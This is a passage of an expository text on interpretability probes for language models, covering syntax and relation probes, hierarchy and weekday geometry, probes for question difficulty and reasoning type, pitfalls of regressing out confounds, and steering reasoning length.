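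Semantic axes may have the same weakness, because researchers build them from strong opposites such as "kind" and "cruel". Before using an axis to rank words that are all fairly kind, it makes sense to calculate its correlation with human ratings for those words alone.

### What agreement with human ratings proves

Some agreement between models and people is to be expected. Goodfire's *Meandering on Manifolds* attributes the match between emotion maps to the fact that emotional humans wrote the training text. If people often write about soft things as kind and about grief as unpleasant, a model that predicts their words well has to learn these associations.

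Agreement with people is most useful as a check on the measurement. An axis meant to measure kindness would be unlikely to order 360 words as people do if it mainly tracked word frequency or length. The results also show that a model can learn much of this structure from text, without having touched anything soft or felt grief, so they are not evidence that the model has feelings. Sun and colleagues explicitly make no such claim.

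A similar map also doesn't mean that the model processes emotions as people do. Choi and Weber found a V-shaped arrangement in recordings of human brain activity too. But if strong feelings tend to be more arousing than weak ones, any system that represents valence and arousal accurately could produce a V, however it works internally.

The choice of words can also create a pattern. In the study of 171 emotions, 93 fell on the negative half of Gemma's valence axis because the list contained many negative words, not because the model leans towards negative emotions. The researchers checked this against independent human ratings, which were available for 161 of the words. The ratings alone would have put 101 of these on the negative half, but only 88 fell there.

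A more demanding test would use an invented word, since the model could not have learned its associations in training. One could describe the word in the prompt as the name of a cruel winter festival and see whether its hidden state moves towards the cruel end of the axis. Changing "cruel" to "kind" in the description should move it back. The preference probe passed a similar test when its scores followed changes in the persona while the task stayed the same.

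## Recovering relations and hierarchies from distances and angles

A single direction, such as a semantic axis, gives each hidden state one number, and some information doesn't fit on such a scale. "Cats often chase mice" and "Mice often chase cats" contain the same words but swap the animals' roles. A scale from general to specific could put "dog" and "trout" at the same end without showing that one is a mammal and the other a fish. A line with the days of the week in order puts Monday and Sunday at opposite ends, although they are neighbours. Researchers look for such structure in the distances and angles between hidden states.

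### Parse trees as distances

A parse tree links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on. In "Cats often chase mice", all three other words depend on "chase". They are therefore one step from "chase" and two steps from each other. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for a matrix B, the same for every sentence, that turns hidden states into these step counts:

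|B(hᵢ − hⱼ)|² ≈ number of steps between words i and j

Training adjusts B to make the two sides as close as possible on sentences that people have already parsed. Suppose hidden states had four entries, and B simply dropped the last one:

| Word | Hidden state h | Bh |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | (1, 0, 0, −2) | (1, 0, 0) |
| often | (0, 1, 0, 3) | (0, 1, 0) |
| chase | (0, 0, 0, 5) | (0, 0, 0) |
| mice | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |

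In the original space, the squared distance from "Cats" to "chase" is 50, and to "mice" it is 6, which doesn't match the grammar. After we apply B, these distances become 1 and 2, which match the tree, as do those for the other four pairs. To draw the tree from the distances, we connect the closest words first and skip any link that would close a loop.

Plain distances couldn't reproduce this tree. If "Cats" and "mice" were both at distance 1 from "chase" and 2 from each other, "chase" would have to be halfway between them. It would also have to be halfway between "Cats" and "often", so "often" and "mice" would be in the same place. Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* adds that squared distances worked considerably better in practice.

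Hewitt and Manning fitted another matrix so that |Bh|² matched a word's depth, the number of steps from the top of the tree. In the example, "chase" has depth 0 and the other words have depth 1. Depth shows which of two linked words depends on the other.

They found such matrices for BERT and ELMo, but not for simple baselines such as word vectors without context. The blog post also shows that subjects stay close to their verbs in BERT's representations even as more nouns come between them. The reconstructed trees still contained mistakes that a parser would never make, such as linking "the" to a verb.

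### Adding angles

Swapping "cats" and "mice" leaves every distance and depth in the tree the same, so the structural probe doesn't show who is chasing whom. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) adds the missing information with a polar probe. The name refers to polar coordinates, which describe a position by a distance and an angle, and not to polarity or opposites.

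The polar probe also learns one matrix B, and distances still show which words are linked. The direction of B(hᵢ − hⱼ) shows the type of link, such as subject or object. Training pushes the cosine similarity between two links towards 1 if they have the same type and towards 0 otherwise. The average of all the link vectors of one type is the prototype for that type. The probe gives a new link the type of the prototype with which it has the largest absolute cosine similarity. The sign of that similarity shows which word depends on which.

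In the example, subtracting the verb from the subject gives (1, 0, 0), and subtracting it from the object gives (0, 0, 1). In "Mice often chase cats", "Mice" should therefore be at (1, 0, 0) and "cats" at (0, 0, 1). Subtracting the subject from the verb gives (−1, 0, 0), which has the same type but the opposite orientation.

Diego-Simón and colleagues tested the polar probe on sentences from blogs, emails and reviews. Its AUROC for recognising links of the same type was 0.95, compared with 0.74 for the structural probe and 0.50 for a polar probe on an untrained model. The raw hidden states reached 0.80, probably because nouns cluster together, as do verbs.

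Reconstructing the whole tree was harder. At layer 16, the probe got a link, its type and its orientation all correct for 70% of links in BERT-large, 63% in Llama-2-7B and 61% in Mistral-7B. BERT may have done better because its attention runs in both directions, whereas in the other two models only the later word's representation can encode how two words are related.

### Relations described in a text

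*Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to meaning instead of grammar. It used descriptions of invented situations, which the model couldn't have memorised. The descriptions covered objects on a grid, variables ordered by size, people who follow or help each other, family trees and metro maps.

Each text stated the relations in random order and with random phrasing, for example "James is the dad of Joseph" or "Joseph is the son of James". It ended with a question that listed the names in a fixed order, such as "Who are James, Joseph, and Amelia?", and the probe used only the hidden states at these final names. This prevents the probe from using the distance between words in the description as a proxy for the relation between people. Because the final names come after the description, their hidden states can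 also include information from all of it.

For each kind of text, the researchers trained probes on 30 situations, each described in 20 ways, and tested them on 50 new situations. They mainly used Llama-3.1-8B. The rank correlation between distances in the probe's space and the number of steps between entities peaked at about 0.80 in layers 12 to 15. A second score, which compares the angles with the correct relation types, peaked at about 0.50 to 0.70. Both scores were close to zero in an untrained copy of the model.

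New wordings for the relations lowered the probes' scores only modestly, but new names lowered them much more, so the probes rely partly on particular names. For family trees, the probes could already read the relation types fairly well in early layers, probably because first names reveal gender and only a woman can be someone's mother. Larger situations were also much harder. Adding two entities more than halved the type scores for metro maps and for people following or helping each other.

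Some structures can't fit this geometry exactly. Adding two vectors gives the same result in either order, so a perfect polar code would put a person's maternal grandfather (a step to the mother, then to the father) and paternal grandmother (the same steps reversed) in the same place. Sisters don't fit either, because each is the other's sister and one vector can't point both ways, so the researchers gave the sibling relation no direction of its own.

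The model was asked questions such as which variable is immediately greater than y, to test whether the geometry matters for its answers. When the probe made larger errors about relation types, the model tended to give the correct answer a lower score. Errors in the distances showed no such connection.

They also steered the hidden state at the correct answer's name along the direction of a relation. In the middle layers, this made the correct answer more likely, while steering the opposite way made it less likely. Damage to the hidden state alone would not explain these opposite effects. But they always moved the correct entity. It would be a stronger test to move a wrong entity into the right position relative to y and check whether it became the model's answer.

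### What is a kind of what

A model's general knowledge usually includes hierarchies such as Osaka, Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied hierarchies of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. They used four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and kept only examples for which the model identified the right parent.

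Their method starts from the model's own computation. They measured how small changes to the hidden state at "Osaka" affect a later hidden state that represents "Japan", and averaged the results over eight examples. This gives an approximate map from child to parent:

parent ≈ W · child + b

Each level of each hierarchy has its own map. Running the map backwards from "Japan" gives a direction for "part of Japan" in the space of child hidden states. To find a child's parent, the researchers chose the direction whose dot product with the child's hidden state was largest.

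They tested the maps on branches left out of the fitting. For places, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested them on Asia and Africa. In Llama-3.1-8B, the method found the right parent for 52% of research topics and 93% of organisations, with the other three domains in between. A linear support vector machine scored only 36% to 72%, even though its training data included some of the test data.

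The intervention subtracted "part of France" from the hidden states at "Paris" and added "part of Germany". It counted as a success if Germany became more likely than France. In Llama-3.1-8B, 35% to 67% of such interventions succeeded, depending on the domain. In Qwen3-14B, only 12% succeeded for organisms, although the method identified the right parent 76% of the time.

A linear change can work in Qwen3-14B, which casts some doubt on the suggestion by Sakata and colleagues that the model may not represent the relevant features linearly. In their appendix, swapping plain class averages changed 54% of the model's predictions about organisms when the prompt was an unfinished sentence, compared with 15% when it was a multiple-choice question. Much of the difficulty therefore came from the prompt.

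They also varied how many directions the inverted map kept. Reading and intervening together worked best with about 150 to 250 directions, out of 3,072 to 5,120. The model may not use that many dimensions to store the hierarchy. If W shrinks a direction to a hundredth of its length, the inverse enlarges it a hundredfold, along with any error in the estimate. With only eight examples per map, dropping such directions would help however many dimensions the model uses.

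Maps from one domain often predicted the right parents in another, but interventions mostly failed outside the domain they came from. The directions that affect the model's output therefore seem to be more domain-specific than the information a probe can decode.

Sakata and colleagues conclude that the domains nevertheless have a similar shape. In their plots, concepts cluster by branch and then spread out by level. To compare shapes, they imagined a growing ball around every point and recorded when clusters merged and loops appeared and disappeared. The difference between two hierarchies was typically 0.3 to 2.5, compared with about 4.3 between a hierarchy and nouns from ordinary texts.

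This comparison is weaker than it looks because the two sets of vectors were processed differently. The researchers passed the hierarchy vectors through the inverted map, averaged them and scaled them to length 1, but took the vectors for ordinary nouns directly from the model. The processing alone could have made the hierarchies resemble each other. A better comparison would use the same hierarchies with randomly assigned parents.

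### Weekdays in a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months in circles. They found the circles by grouping similar components of sparse autoencoders, without using labels for the days, and inspecting the resulting plots.

To read a day from its circle, we number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6 and fit a matrix P with two rows:

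Ph ≈ (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

where k is the number of the day. The cosine is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so it can't tell them apart. The sine is 0.78 for Tuesday and −0.78 for Sunday. Each output is an ordinary weighted sum, so the readout is linear even though the feature needs two dimensions.

Engels and colleagues call such a feature irreducible if no rotation of the axes splits it into independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude are their example of a feature that splits into independent parts. A circle doesn't split this way because its two coordinates, the cosine and sine of an angle, constrain each other. If the cosine is 1, the sine has to be 0.

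They then gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "Two days from Monday is". In early layers, moving the hidden state to another day's position on the circle changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole hidden state. Later layers therefore get information about the day from the circle, but the model may not find the answer by moving around it.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B apparently works out six months after August by adding 6 and 8, August's number, then converting 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the hidden state from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model usually answered February. Copying in the other direction made it answer an addition problem with 14, or sometimes 114. Removing 28 neurons from one layer reduced its accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, and most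 of those neurons also took part in calculations with months, weekdays or hours.

The gaps between days may not represent anything either. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" lies slightly closer to Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B in *Spokes, not a Ring*. Clock times moved the hidden state by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it by similar amounts to the clock times.

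Steering halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push along a direction outside the plane of the circle changed it by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days mostly moved hidden states towards the centre of the circle rather than into the gaps between days. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. Something continuous, such as colour, might behave differently.

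### How much structure comes from the learned map?

Researchers train these probes to produce the shape they are looking for, so the shape alone is weak evidence. The matrix B could fit a wrong parse tree for "Cats often chase mice" as well as the right one, just as a linear probe can fit random labels. Stronger evidence comes from showing that the same B recovers the parse trees of many new sentences.

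The right angles between relation types in a polar probe aren't a discovery about the model either. The probe is trained to produce them, and B can change the angles between directions, as rescaling an entry does. A successful polar probe shows that relation types have consistent and distinct directions, but those directions need not be at right angles in the model.

In the 2026 study, Diego-Simón and colleagues also tried learning the prototypes without the matrix B. Recovery of the distances was then close to chance, and the relation types could be read only for family trees and objects on a grid. Hidden states contain much besides these relations, so needing a matrix doesn't make the result an artefact. But the distances appear only after B has discarded or rescaled most of that other information, and no experiment has shown that the model's later layers do anything similar.

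Comparing with an untrained model doesn't show whether the geometry comes from the trained model or from the probe's learned map. An untrained model doesn't encode who is related to whom, so a probe would fail on it even if the map supplied all the geometry. A better control would train the probe to produce a different shape from the same information. For weekdays, the probe could be trained to place the days around the circle in a scrambled order. If it fitted that order as well as the calendar order on new prompts, the calendar order would have come from the training labels.

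The evidence for weekdays also includes a test that needs no learned map. Gupta and colleagues calculated the shortest round trip through the seven days' average hidden states, using distances in the full space. Every time they fitted a circle, this trip followed calendar order, which is one of 360 possible round trips through seven points.

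## Probes for cognitive demand and type of reasoning

Researchers have also used probes to look for what a task requires, rather than what it is about. Before it starts to answer, a model might represent a request to recall a date differently from a request to design an experiment. Two studies from 2026 looked for such differences, one between levels of cognitive demand and the other between types of reasoning. In both, linear probes separated the categories with high accuracy. One team took this as evidence that models represent cognitive demand, while the other attributed it entirely to the format of the tasks. The labels in both studies depended so closely on the origin or wording of the questions that we can't tell from the results which explanation is right.

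### Six levels of Bloom's taxonomy

Teachers often sort questions by Bloom's taxonomy, which has six levels: Remember, Understand, Apply, Analyse, Evaluate and Create. For *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026) collected 1,128 questions, 188 for each level. They ran each question through four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and took the hidden state at its last token. At every layer, they trained a logistic regression on 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest.

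Accuracy first reached 90% between layers 2 and 11, depending on the model, and then stayed high. Guessing would give 16.7%. Raimondi and Gabbrielli conclude that models organise questions by cognitive level early in processing.

They also trained two classifiers on the text alone. One used word counts and scored 73%, and the other used vectors from a separate embedding model and scored 62%. Word counts therefore account for about three quarters of the probe's advantage over guessing. Question length probably contributed little, because it did not differ significantly between levels (p = 0.053).

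Most of the probes' mistakes were between neighbouring levels, such as Analyse and Evaluate. If the mistakes had been spread evenly, only a third would have been between neighbours. Raimondi and Gabbrielli take this as a sign that the models preserve the order of the taxonomy. But at 90% accuracy, the probes made only about 23 mistakes per model on the 226 test questions, and neighbouring levels may also have similar wording. The probes also confused Apply with Create, which are three levels apart. Raimondi and Gabbrielli suggest this is because questions at both levels often use imperatives. If so, the probes relied at least partly on phrasing.

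As further evidence, they report that the average hidden states of neighbouring levels are further apart in deeper layers. But they used raw distances, which tend to grow with depth anyway because the hidden-state vectors get longer.

### Where the questions and labels came from

The levels are balanced overall, but they can't be balanced within each source. One source was a collection of textbook questions on subjects such as biology, law and history, which Hadifar, Bitew and colleagues (2022) describe in *EduQG*. Only 903 of those questions have a Bloom level, and none are at the top two levels. If Raimondi and Gabbrielli used each question once, the other source must have supplied at least these numbers:

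| Level | Labelled questions in EduQG | Minimum from the other source, out of 188 |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | 660 | 0 |
| Understand | 114 | 74 |
| Apply | 110 | 78 |
| Analyse | 19 | 169 |
| Evaluate | 0 | 188 |
| Create | 0 | 188 |

The other source was *Dataset of computer science course queries from students* (Uz Zaman, Islam and colleagues, 2024), with 8,811 questions from 126 students in Bangladesh. The highest levels therefore consist almost entirely of students' questions from computing courses, while the lowest could consist entirely of textbook questions on other subjects. Raimondi and Gabbrielli don't report the split between sources at each level.

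The source alone can't explain an accuracy of 90%. A classifier that knew only which of the two sources a question came from could predict at most two of the six levels, and so score at most 33%. The labels on the students' questions are a more serious problem, because Uz Zaman and colleagues assigned them with an algorithm that looked for keywords associated with each level. "Who designed the first compiler?" asks only for a fact, but such an algorithm would probably assign it a high level because "design" is a typical keyword for Create.

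A probe could therefore succeed by recognising which level a verb usually belongs to, and this could also explain why it did better than word counts. A word-count classifier can't connect "devise" with "design" unless both appear in its training data. A language model represents the two words similarly, so a probe trained on one can often classify the other. This requires information about what verbs mean, but not about the cognitive demand of a question. A better text-only baseline would be the keyword algorithm itself, which labelled at least 62% of the dataset and should reproduce those labels almost perfectly.

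The algorithm's scores are also ambiguous. It adds 10 points for a Remember word, 20 for an Understand or Apply word, 25 for Analyse, 35 for Evaluate and 40 for Create. A total of 20 could therefore mean Understand or Apply, and 40 could mean either Create or a combination of Understand and Apply. Raimondi and Gabbrielli don't explain how they converted the scores into levels. If they counted every 40 as Create, some of their Create questions contain Apply words instead, which would be another reason for the probe to confuse Apply and Create.

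### A steering test scored by the probe

To test whether a model uses this information, Raimondi and Gabbrielli steered one model towards Create. For a question at a lower level, the steering vector was

v = average for Create − average for that level

They then used the probe to classify the steered hidden states, and the predicted level rose by about 1 to 1.5 on average.

Some increase in the predicted level is almost guaranteed. If the average is (1, 0) for Remember and (4, 2) for Create, the vector is (3, 2), and adding it to the Remember average gives the Create average. A probe that separates the two groups will then predict a higher level, whether or not the vector affects the model's answer. If the probe reads a later layer, much of the vector will usually still be there, because later layers only add to the residual stream. Raimondi and Gabbrielli acknowledge that the shift isn't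 sufficient evidence of a causal effect.

They therefore also looked at the generated text. In one example, the unsteered model generated a question about the differences between a histogram and a bar graph, while the steered model generated one about how to interpret a graph. They see this as a move towards analysis, but they also list "compare" as a typical Analyse verb, so the original question was arguably just as analytical. With stronger steering, the text broke down into repeated words while the predicted level kept rising, so the predicted level is a poor measure of the thinking in the output. Ratings from people who don't know which outputs were steered would be a better measure, especially if the comparison included steering along random directions of the same size.

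### Three types of reasoning from three datasets

The other study concerned deduction, induction and abduction. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce explained the difference with an example much like this one:

- Rule: everything in the bag is white.
- Case: these balls were in the bag.
- Result: these balls are white.

Deduction infers the result from the rule and the case. Induction infers the rule from the case and the result. Abduction infers the case from the rule and the result, as a possible explanation of why the balls are white. Only deduction guarantees its conclusion.

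Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, gave Qwen3-14B 750 tasks, 250 for each type:

| Type | Dataset | Task | Options | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | LogiQA 2.0 | Logic problems about a passage | 4 | 73.2% |
| Induction | ARC-Challenge | School science questions | 4 | 93.6% |
| Abduction | αNLI | Choosing the better explanation of two observations | 2 | 91.2% |

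At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe on the last token of the prompt identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy, and a UMAP map showed three separate clusters. A probe for the dataset necessarily scored 100% too, because the two sets of labels are identical. When the researchers used only the two datasets with four options, the probe was still nearly perfect, so it didn't depend only on the number of options.

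They make one good argument that the probe recognised the datasets. Science questions don't all require induction, so a probe that responded only to the type of reasoning should have put some of them in another class. The perfect accuracy suggests that the probe used something else that all the questions in a dataset share. This doesn't rule out that the model also represents the type of reasoning.

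### How to regress out a confound

The main argument of Sahoo and colleagues relies on regressing out confounds. This means predicting each hidden-state entry from the confound, subtracting the prediction, and training a new probe on the remainder.

Suppose one entry is 0.1 times the number of words in a task, plus 3 if the task is deductive:

| | 20 words | 40 words |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive | 5 | 7 |
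| Abductive | 2 | 4 |

If all four combinations are equally common, a regression on length gives

predicted entry = 1.5 + 0.1 × words

The predictions are 3.5 for short tasks and 5.5 for long ones. Subtracting them removes the effect of length but keeps the difference between the types of reasoning, leaving 1.5 for every deductive task and −1.5 for every abductive task.

Now suppose that every deductive task has 40 words and every abductive task has 20, so the only values are 7 and 2. The best line is

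predicted entry = −3 + 0.25 × words

The regression predicts both values exactly, so subtracting its predictions leaves 0 for every task. Length accounted for only 2 of the 5 points between the two values, but the regression attributed all 5 to length. Without short deductive tasks or long abductive ones, the data can't show how much length and type of reasoning each contribute.

### Why accuracy had to fall to chance

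Sahoo and colleagues applied the method in four steps:

1. They described each task with five numbers. Three indicated the dataset (1 for the right one and 0 for the others), and the other two were the number of options and the length of the model's response.
2. For each of the 5,120 entries in the hidden state, they fitted a regression that predicted the entry from these numbers.
3. They subtracted the predictions from the hidden states.
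4. They trained a new probe on what was left.

The new probe's accuracy was about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They conclude that format explains the entire separation and that no structure specific to reasoning remains.

That conclusion doesn't follow. The regression is given the dataset each task came from, so it can predict the average hidden state of each dataset. Subtracting the predictions leaves all three datasets with practically the same average. *LEACE* (2023), which introduces a method for removing concepts from hidden states, proves that when all classes have the same average, no linear probe trained with logistic regression or least squares can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess.

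Each type of reasoning came from only one dataset, so giving the datasets the same average also gave the types the same average. The probe's accuracy would have fallen to about chance even if the model had represented the type of reasoning perfectly. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of format from those of reasoning type, so it doesn't show that format explains everything.

Format and topic are still the most likely explanation for much of the separation. Logic problems, science questions and pairs of everyday observations differ so much in wording that a classifier using word counts would probably separate them too. This is a judgement about the datasets, and the regression provides no further evidence for it.

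Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that regressing out the dataset may have removed signal. They suggest regressing out only the number of options and the response length, but this wouldn't solve the problem. Only the abductive tasks have two options, so regressing out the option count would still remove the difference between abduction and the average of the other two types. The deductive and inductive tasks would probably remain separable, but we still wouldn't know whether format or reasoning was the cause. Response length is also a doubtful confound, because if abduction naturally takes fewer words, a short response is partly an effect of the type of reasoning.

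### Other ways that regression can mislead

Regressing out a confound can remove real signal even when the confound and the label don't coincide exactly. In *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* (Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2022), one experiment predicted people's ages from brain scans. Head movement was a confound because older people move more in the scanner. When the researchers used the training data to estimate the effect of movement and subtracted it from all the scans, the average error was 8.2 years, worse than the 7.1 years they got with shuffled ages. The scans therefore seemed to contain no usable information about age.

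They then left the scans unchanged and tested the predictor on people selected so that age and movement were almost unrelated. The error was 5.1 years, compared with 7.3 for shuffled ages, so the scans contained information about age that the regression had removed.

Regression can even add information about the confound when the classifier is nonlinear. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Confound-leakage* by using the label itself as the confound, which is effectively what Sahoo and colleagues did. A decision tree's AUROC on data about bank customers rose from 0.75 to 0.98 after the regression. When the researchers shuffled every feature first, it rose from 0.48 to 0.99, so the information must have come from the regression.

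This can happen because subtracting a different average from each class leaves a trace. Suppose a feature takes only whole numbers, with an average of 0.3 in one class and 0.4 in the other. After subtraction, a value of 1 becomes 0.7 in the first class and 0.6 in the second, and a value of 2 becomes 1.7 or 1.6. A decision tree can use the decimals to identify the class. In Hamdan and colleagues' tests, linear classifiers didn't benefit from this. So if an MLP succeeds after regression and a linear probe fails, the MLP may be using this trace instead of a nonlinear representation.

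### Option count, written reasoning and steering

Sahoo and colleagues also report that a classifier given only the number of options scored 33.3%, and present this as evidence that option count partly separates the types, but 33.3% is chance. Tasks with two options are always abductive, so the classifier should get all 250 of them right. For tasks with four options, it could always answer "deduction" and get another 250 right, for a total of 500 out of 750 (66.7%). We would expect a score of 33.3% if the classifier received the same number for every task, so the code may contain an error. Such an error wouldn't make the main regression any more or less reliable, because the dataset already determines the number of options.

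Their other evidence is behavioural. They wrote a description of each type of reasoning and used hidden states from the last layer to find which description was most similar to the model's written reasoning. The closest description matched the intended type for 42.5% of tasks. They call this only slightly above chance and conclude that the model uses largely the same strategy for all three types.

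With 750 tasks, however, chance would rarely produce a score more than about 3.5 percentage points from 33.3%, so the responses did differ between the datasets, though perhaps only in topic. Similarity to a short description is also a crude measure of reasoning, so low agreement is weak evidence that the strategies were the same.

In the steering test, they added the difference between two types' average hidden states at layer 32. They used at most 15 tasks that the model had previously got wrong and counted how many it now got right. Steering corrected 40% of them, compared with an average of 31.7% for random directions. With 15 tasks, this is a difference of about one task. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well, which gives

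p = (5 + 1) / (20 + 1) = 0.286

Even if the steering direction had beaten all 20 random directions, p would have been 1/21, or 0.048, barely below the usual threshold of 0.05. Accuracy is also the wrong outcome to measure, because a vector that changed the model's reasoning from deduction to abduction could easily make its answers worse. For the type of reasoning itself, Sahoo and colleagues report only that the steering and random directions had comparable effects. The experiment is too small to show that the steering direction has no effect.

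### The same content and format for each type

A better experiment would use the same content and format for every type of reasoning. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of abductive reasoning, notes that too few controlled studies compare the same model across them.

Research on whether models can recognise tests shows how much a crossed design can change the result. Many earlier probes compared benchmark questions with casual user requests, which differ in both purpose and format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) trained such a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, then tested it on user requests rewritten as benchmark questions and on test prompts worded casually. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests but none of the casually worded test prompts, so it had learned to recognise the format.

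Devbunova then trained a probe on all four combinations of purpose and format. The probe misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and recognised all the casual test prompts. This is a large improvement, but the new probe could still have relied on differences between datasets, because all the user requests came from one collection of chatbot conversations and the casual test prompts came from a separate dataset of dialogues.

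To prevent this, each piece of content has to appear in every condition. Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026) provide suitable material in *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*. They combined 27 sets of terms, such as "balls", "are white" and "were in the bag", with eight logical patterns. This produced 216 abductive and 216 deductive problems, all with three options. A crossed experiment could use the same terms in four ways:

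| Rule | Given statement | Answer | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| All things that were in the bag are white | These balls were in the bag | They are white | Deduction |
| All things that were in the bag are white | These balls are white | They were in the bag | Abduction |
| All things that are white were in the bag | These balls are white | They were in the bag | Deduction |
| All things that are white were in the bag | These balls were in the bag | They are white | Abduction |

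Each rule, given statement and answer appears once with each type, so none of them predicts the type by itself. A linear probe can decode the type only if the model has already computed how the two statements are related. Every prompt should also contain the same instruction, such as "Choose the best-supported option." Abe and colleagues asked for a hypothesis in one task and a conclusion in the other, which would reveal the type.

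One superficial cue remains, because the given statement repeats the first half of the rule in the deductive problems and the second half in the abductive ones. Rewriting half of the rules with "only" removes this cue. For example, "Only white things were in the bag" means the same as the first rule but mentions the colour first.

Difficulty could be another confound. With no worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4, now an old model, solved 72% of Abe and colleagues' deductive problems but only 42% of the abductive ones. A probe might therefore detect how hard a problem is, or how uncertain the model is, instead of the type of reasoning. Researchers could compare only problems that the model solves equally reliably. They would also need pairs of terms in which either can explain the other, because being white isn't a natural explanation for having been in the bag. Induction is harder to include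 because the rule is the answer instead of part of the question. Adding an irrelevant rule to every prompt would at least stop a probe from identifying induction by the absence of a rule.

The probe should be tested on terms that don't appear in its training data, and then on ordinary reasoning tasks from several datasets for each type of reasoning. If it succeeded on both, format would no longer be a plausible explanation.

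The same approach would work for Bloom's taxonomy. Each topic would need a question at every level, the same verbs would have to appear at different levels, and teachers would assign the labels. For example, "Who designed the first compiler?" and "Design a simple compiler" share a topic and a verb, but the first only requires recalling a fact, so a probe that put both under Create would be detecting the verb instead of the level.

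## Reading styles of thinking from hidden states

People often solve the same task in different ways, and psychologists call a person's usual way a cognitive style. *The Intelligent Attitude* defines styles as preferences for how people use their abilities. Definitions also commonly require a style to be stable across situations and neither good nor bad in itself, according to *Machine learning-driven model construction for automated classification of cognitive styles*. For example, someone who checks every sum three times and someone who checks it once may be equally good at arithmetic.

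In practice, thinking style is hard to separate from ability. In the 1960s, the psychologist Jerome Kagan showed people a picture with several near copies and asked which one matched it exactly. He classed those who answered slowly with few mistakes as reflective and those who answered quickly with many as impulsive, which left people who were both quick and accurate in neither group.

### Four explanations for a successful probe

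Suppose a model explains why the sky is blue, once through questions and answers and once step by step, and a probe on its hidden states tells the two apart. There are at least four possible reasons for its success:

| What the probe may detect | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The instruction in the prompt | Feed the finished text back without the prompt and probe again |
| The wording of the output | Train a classifier on the text alone, or reword the text |
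| The demand of the task | Use the same tasks for every style |
| A way of processing | Change the hidden states and see whether the model takes a different route to the answer |

The last explanation needs care, because a model can't process the same text in two ways. Its hidden states depend only on its weights and the tokens so far, so any difference between two styles has to start in the prompt or in the words already written. A way of processing can therefore only be a pattern that recurs over many texts, such as working out the answer before writing the explanation instead of while writing it.

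An intervention also needs a better outcome measure than the number of correct answers. Sahoo and colleagues used that number when they steered a model between types of reasoning.

### From slow to fast thinking

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, looked for a direction from slow to fast thinking in reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the shortest chains on a set of maths problems typically began with "To" or "First", and the longest with "Okay" or "Alright". Forcing the chain to begin with "To" made it 5.4 times shorter on average, and the model kept 60% of its usual accuracy. In the 32-billion-parameter version, the chain became 3.3 times shorter and the model kept 68% of its accuracy.

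This trick produced a fast and a slow answer to the same question. The researchers kept about 6,000 pairs in which both answers were right. They used only the first two steps of each fast chain and cut the slow chain to about the same length. They then subtracted the hidden states at the last token of the two texts in each pair, reversed half of the differences, and used the first principal component as the direction. They shortened the chains because whole chains would have differed in length, and the direction might have picked up the signal to stop thinking.

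On held-out pairs, the direction separated fast from slow almost perfectly in the late layers. This alone is weak evidence that the direction captures a way of processing, because the fast and slow chains are worded so differently. In the published example, the fast chain starts factorising an expression almost immediately, while the slow one begins "Okay, so I have this problem here" and explains what a prime number is. A classifier that saw only the words could probably separate such texts too.

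The steering results are more informative. Lin and colleagues added the direction to late layers at every token and tested four models on maths, science and programming. The table shows the average change in accuracy (in percentage points) and in the number of tokens. For comparison, the last column shows the effect of adding "Wait" to the end of a response to make the model continue.

| Model | Slower | Faster | "Wait" added once |
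|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +1.69, +1,607 tokens | −1.12, −1,154 tokens | −0.33, +1,010 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | +1.98, +2,104 tokens | −3.27, −1,681 tokens | −0.02, +673 tokens |
| QwQ-32B | +1.05, +858 tokens | −0.17, −878 tokens | +0.13, +297 tokens |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.15, +726 tokens | −1.35, −575 tokens | −1.90, +146 tokens |

The gains from slower thinking are small, and one of the four benchmarks has only 30 problems. But extra length alone doesn't seem to explain the gains. Adding "Wait" three times lengthened the 7-billion-parameter model's output by 5,285 tokens and lowered its accuracy by 1.23 points. Steering towards faster thinking scored 8 to 11 points higher, depending on the steering strength, than cutting the chain off at the same length and asking for an answer. The steered models were therefore probably reasoning more concisely and not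 just stopping early.

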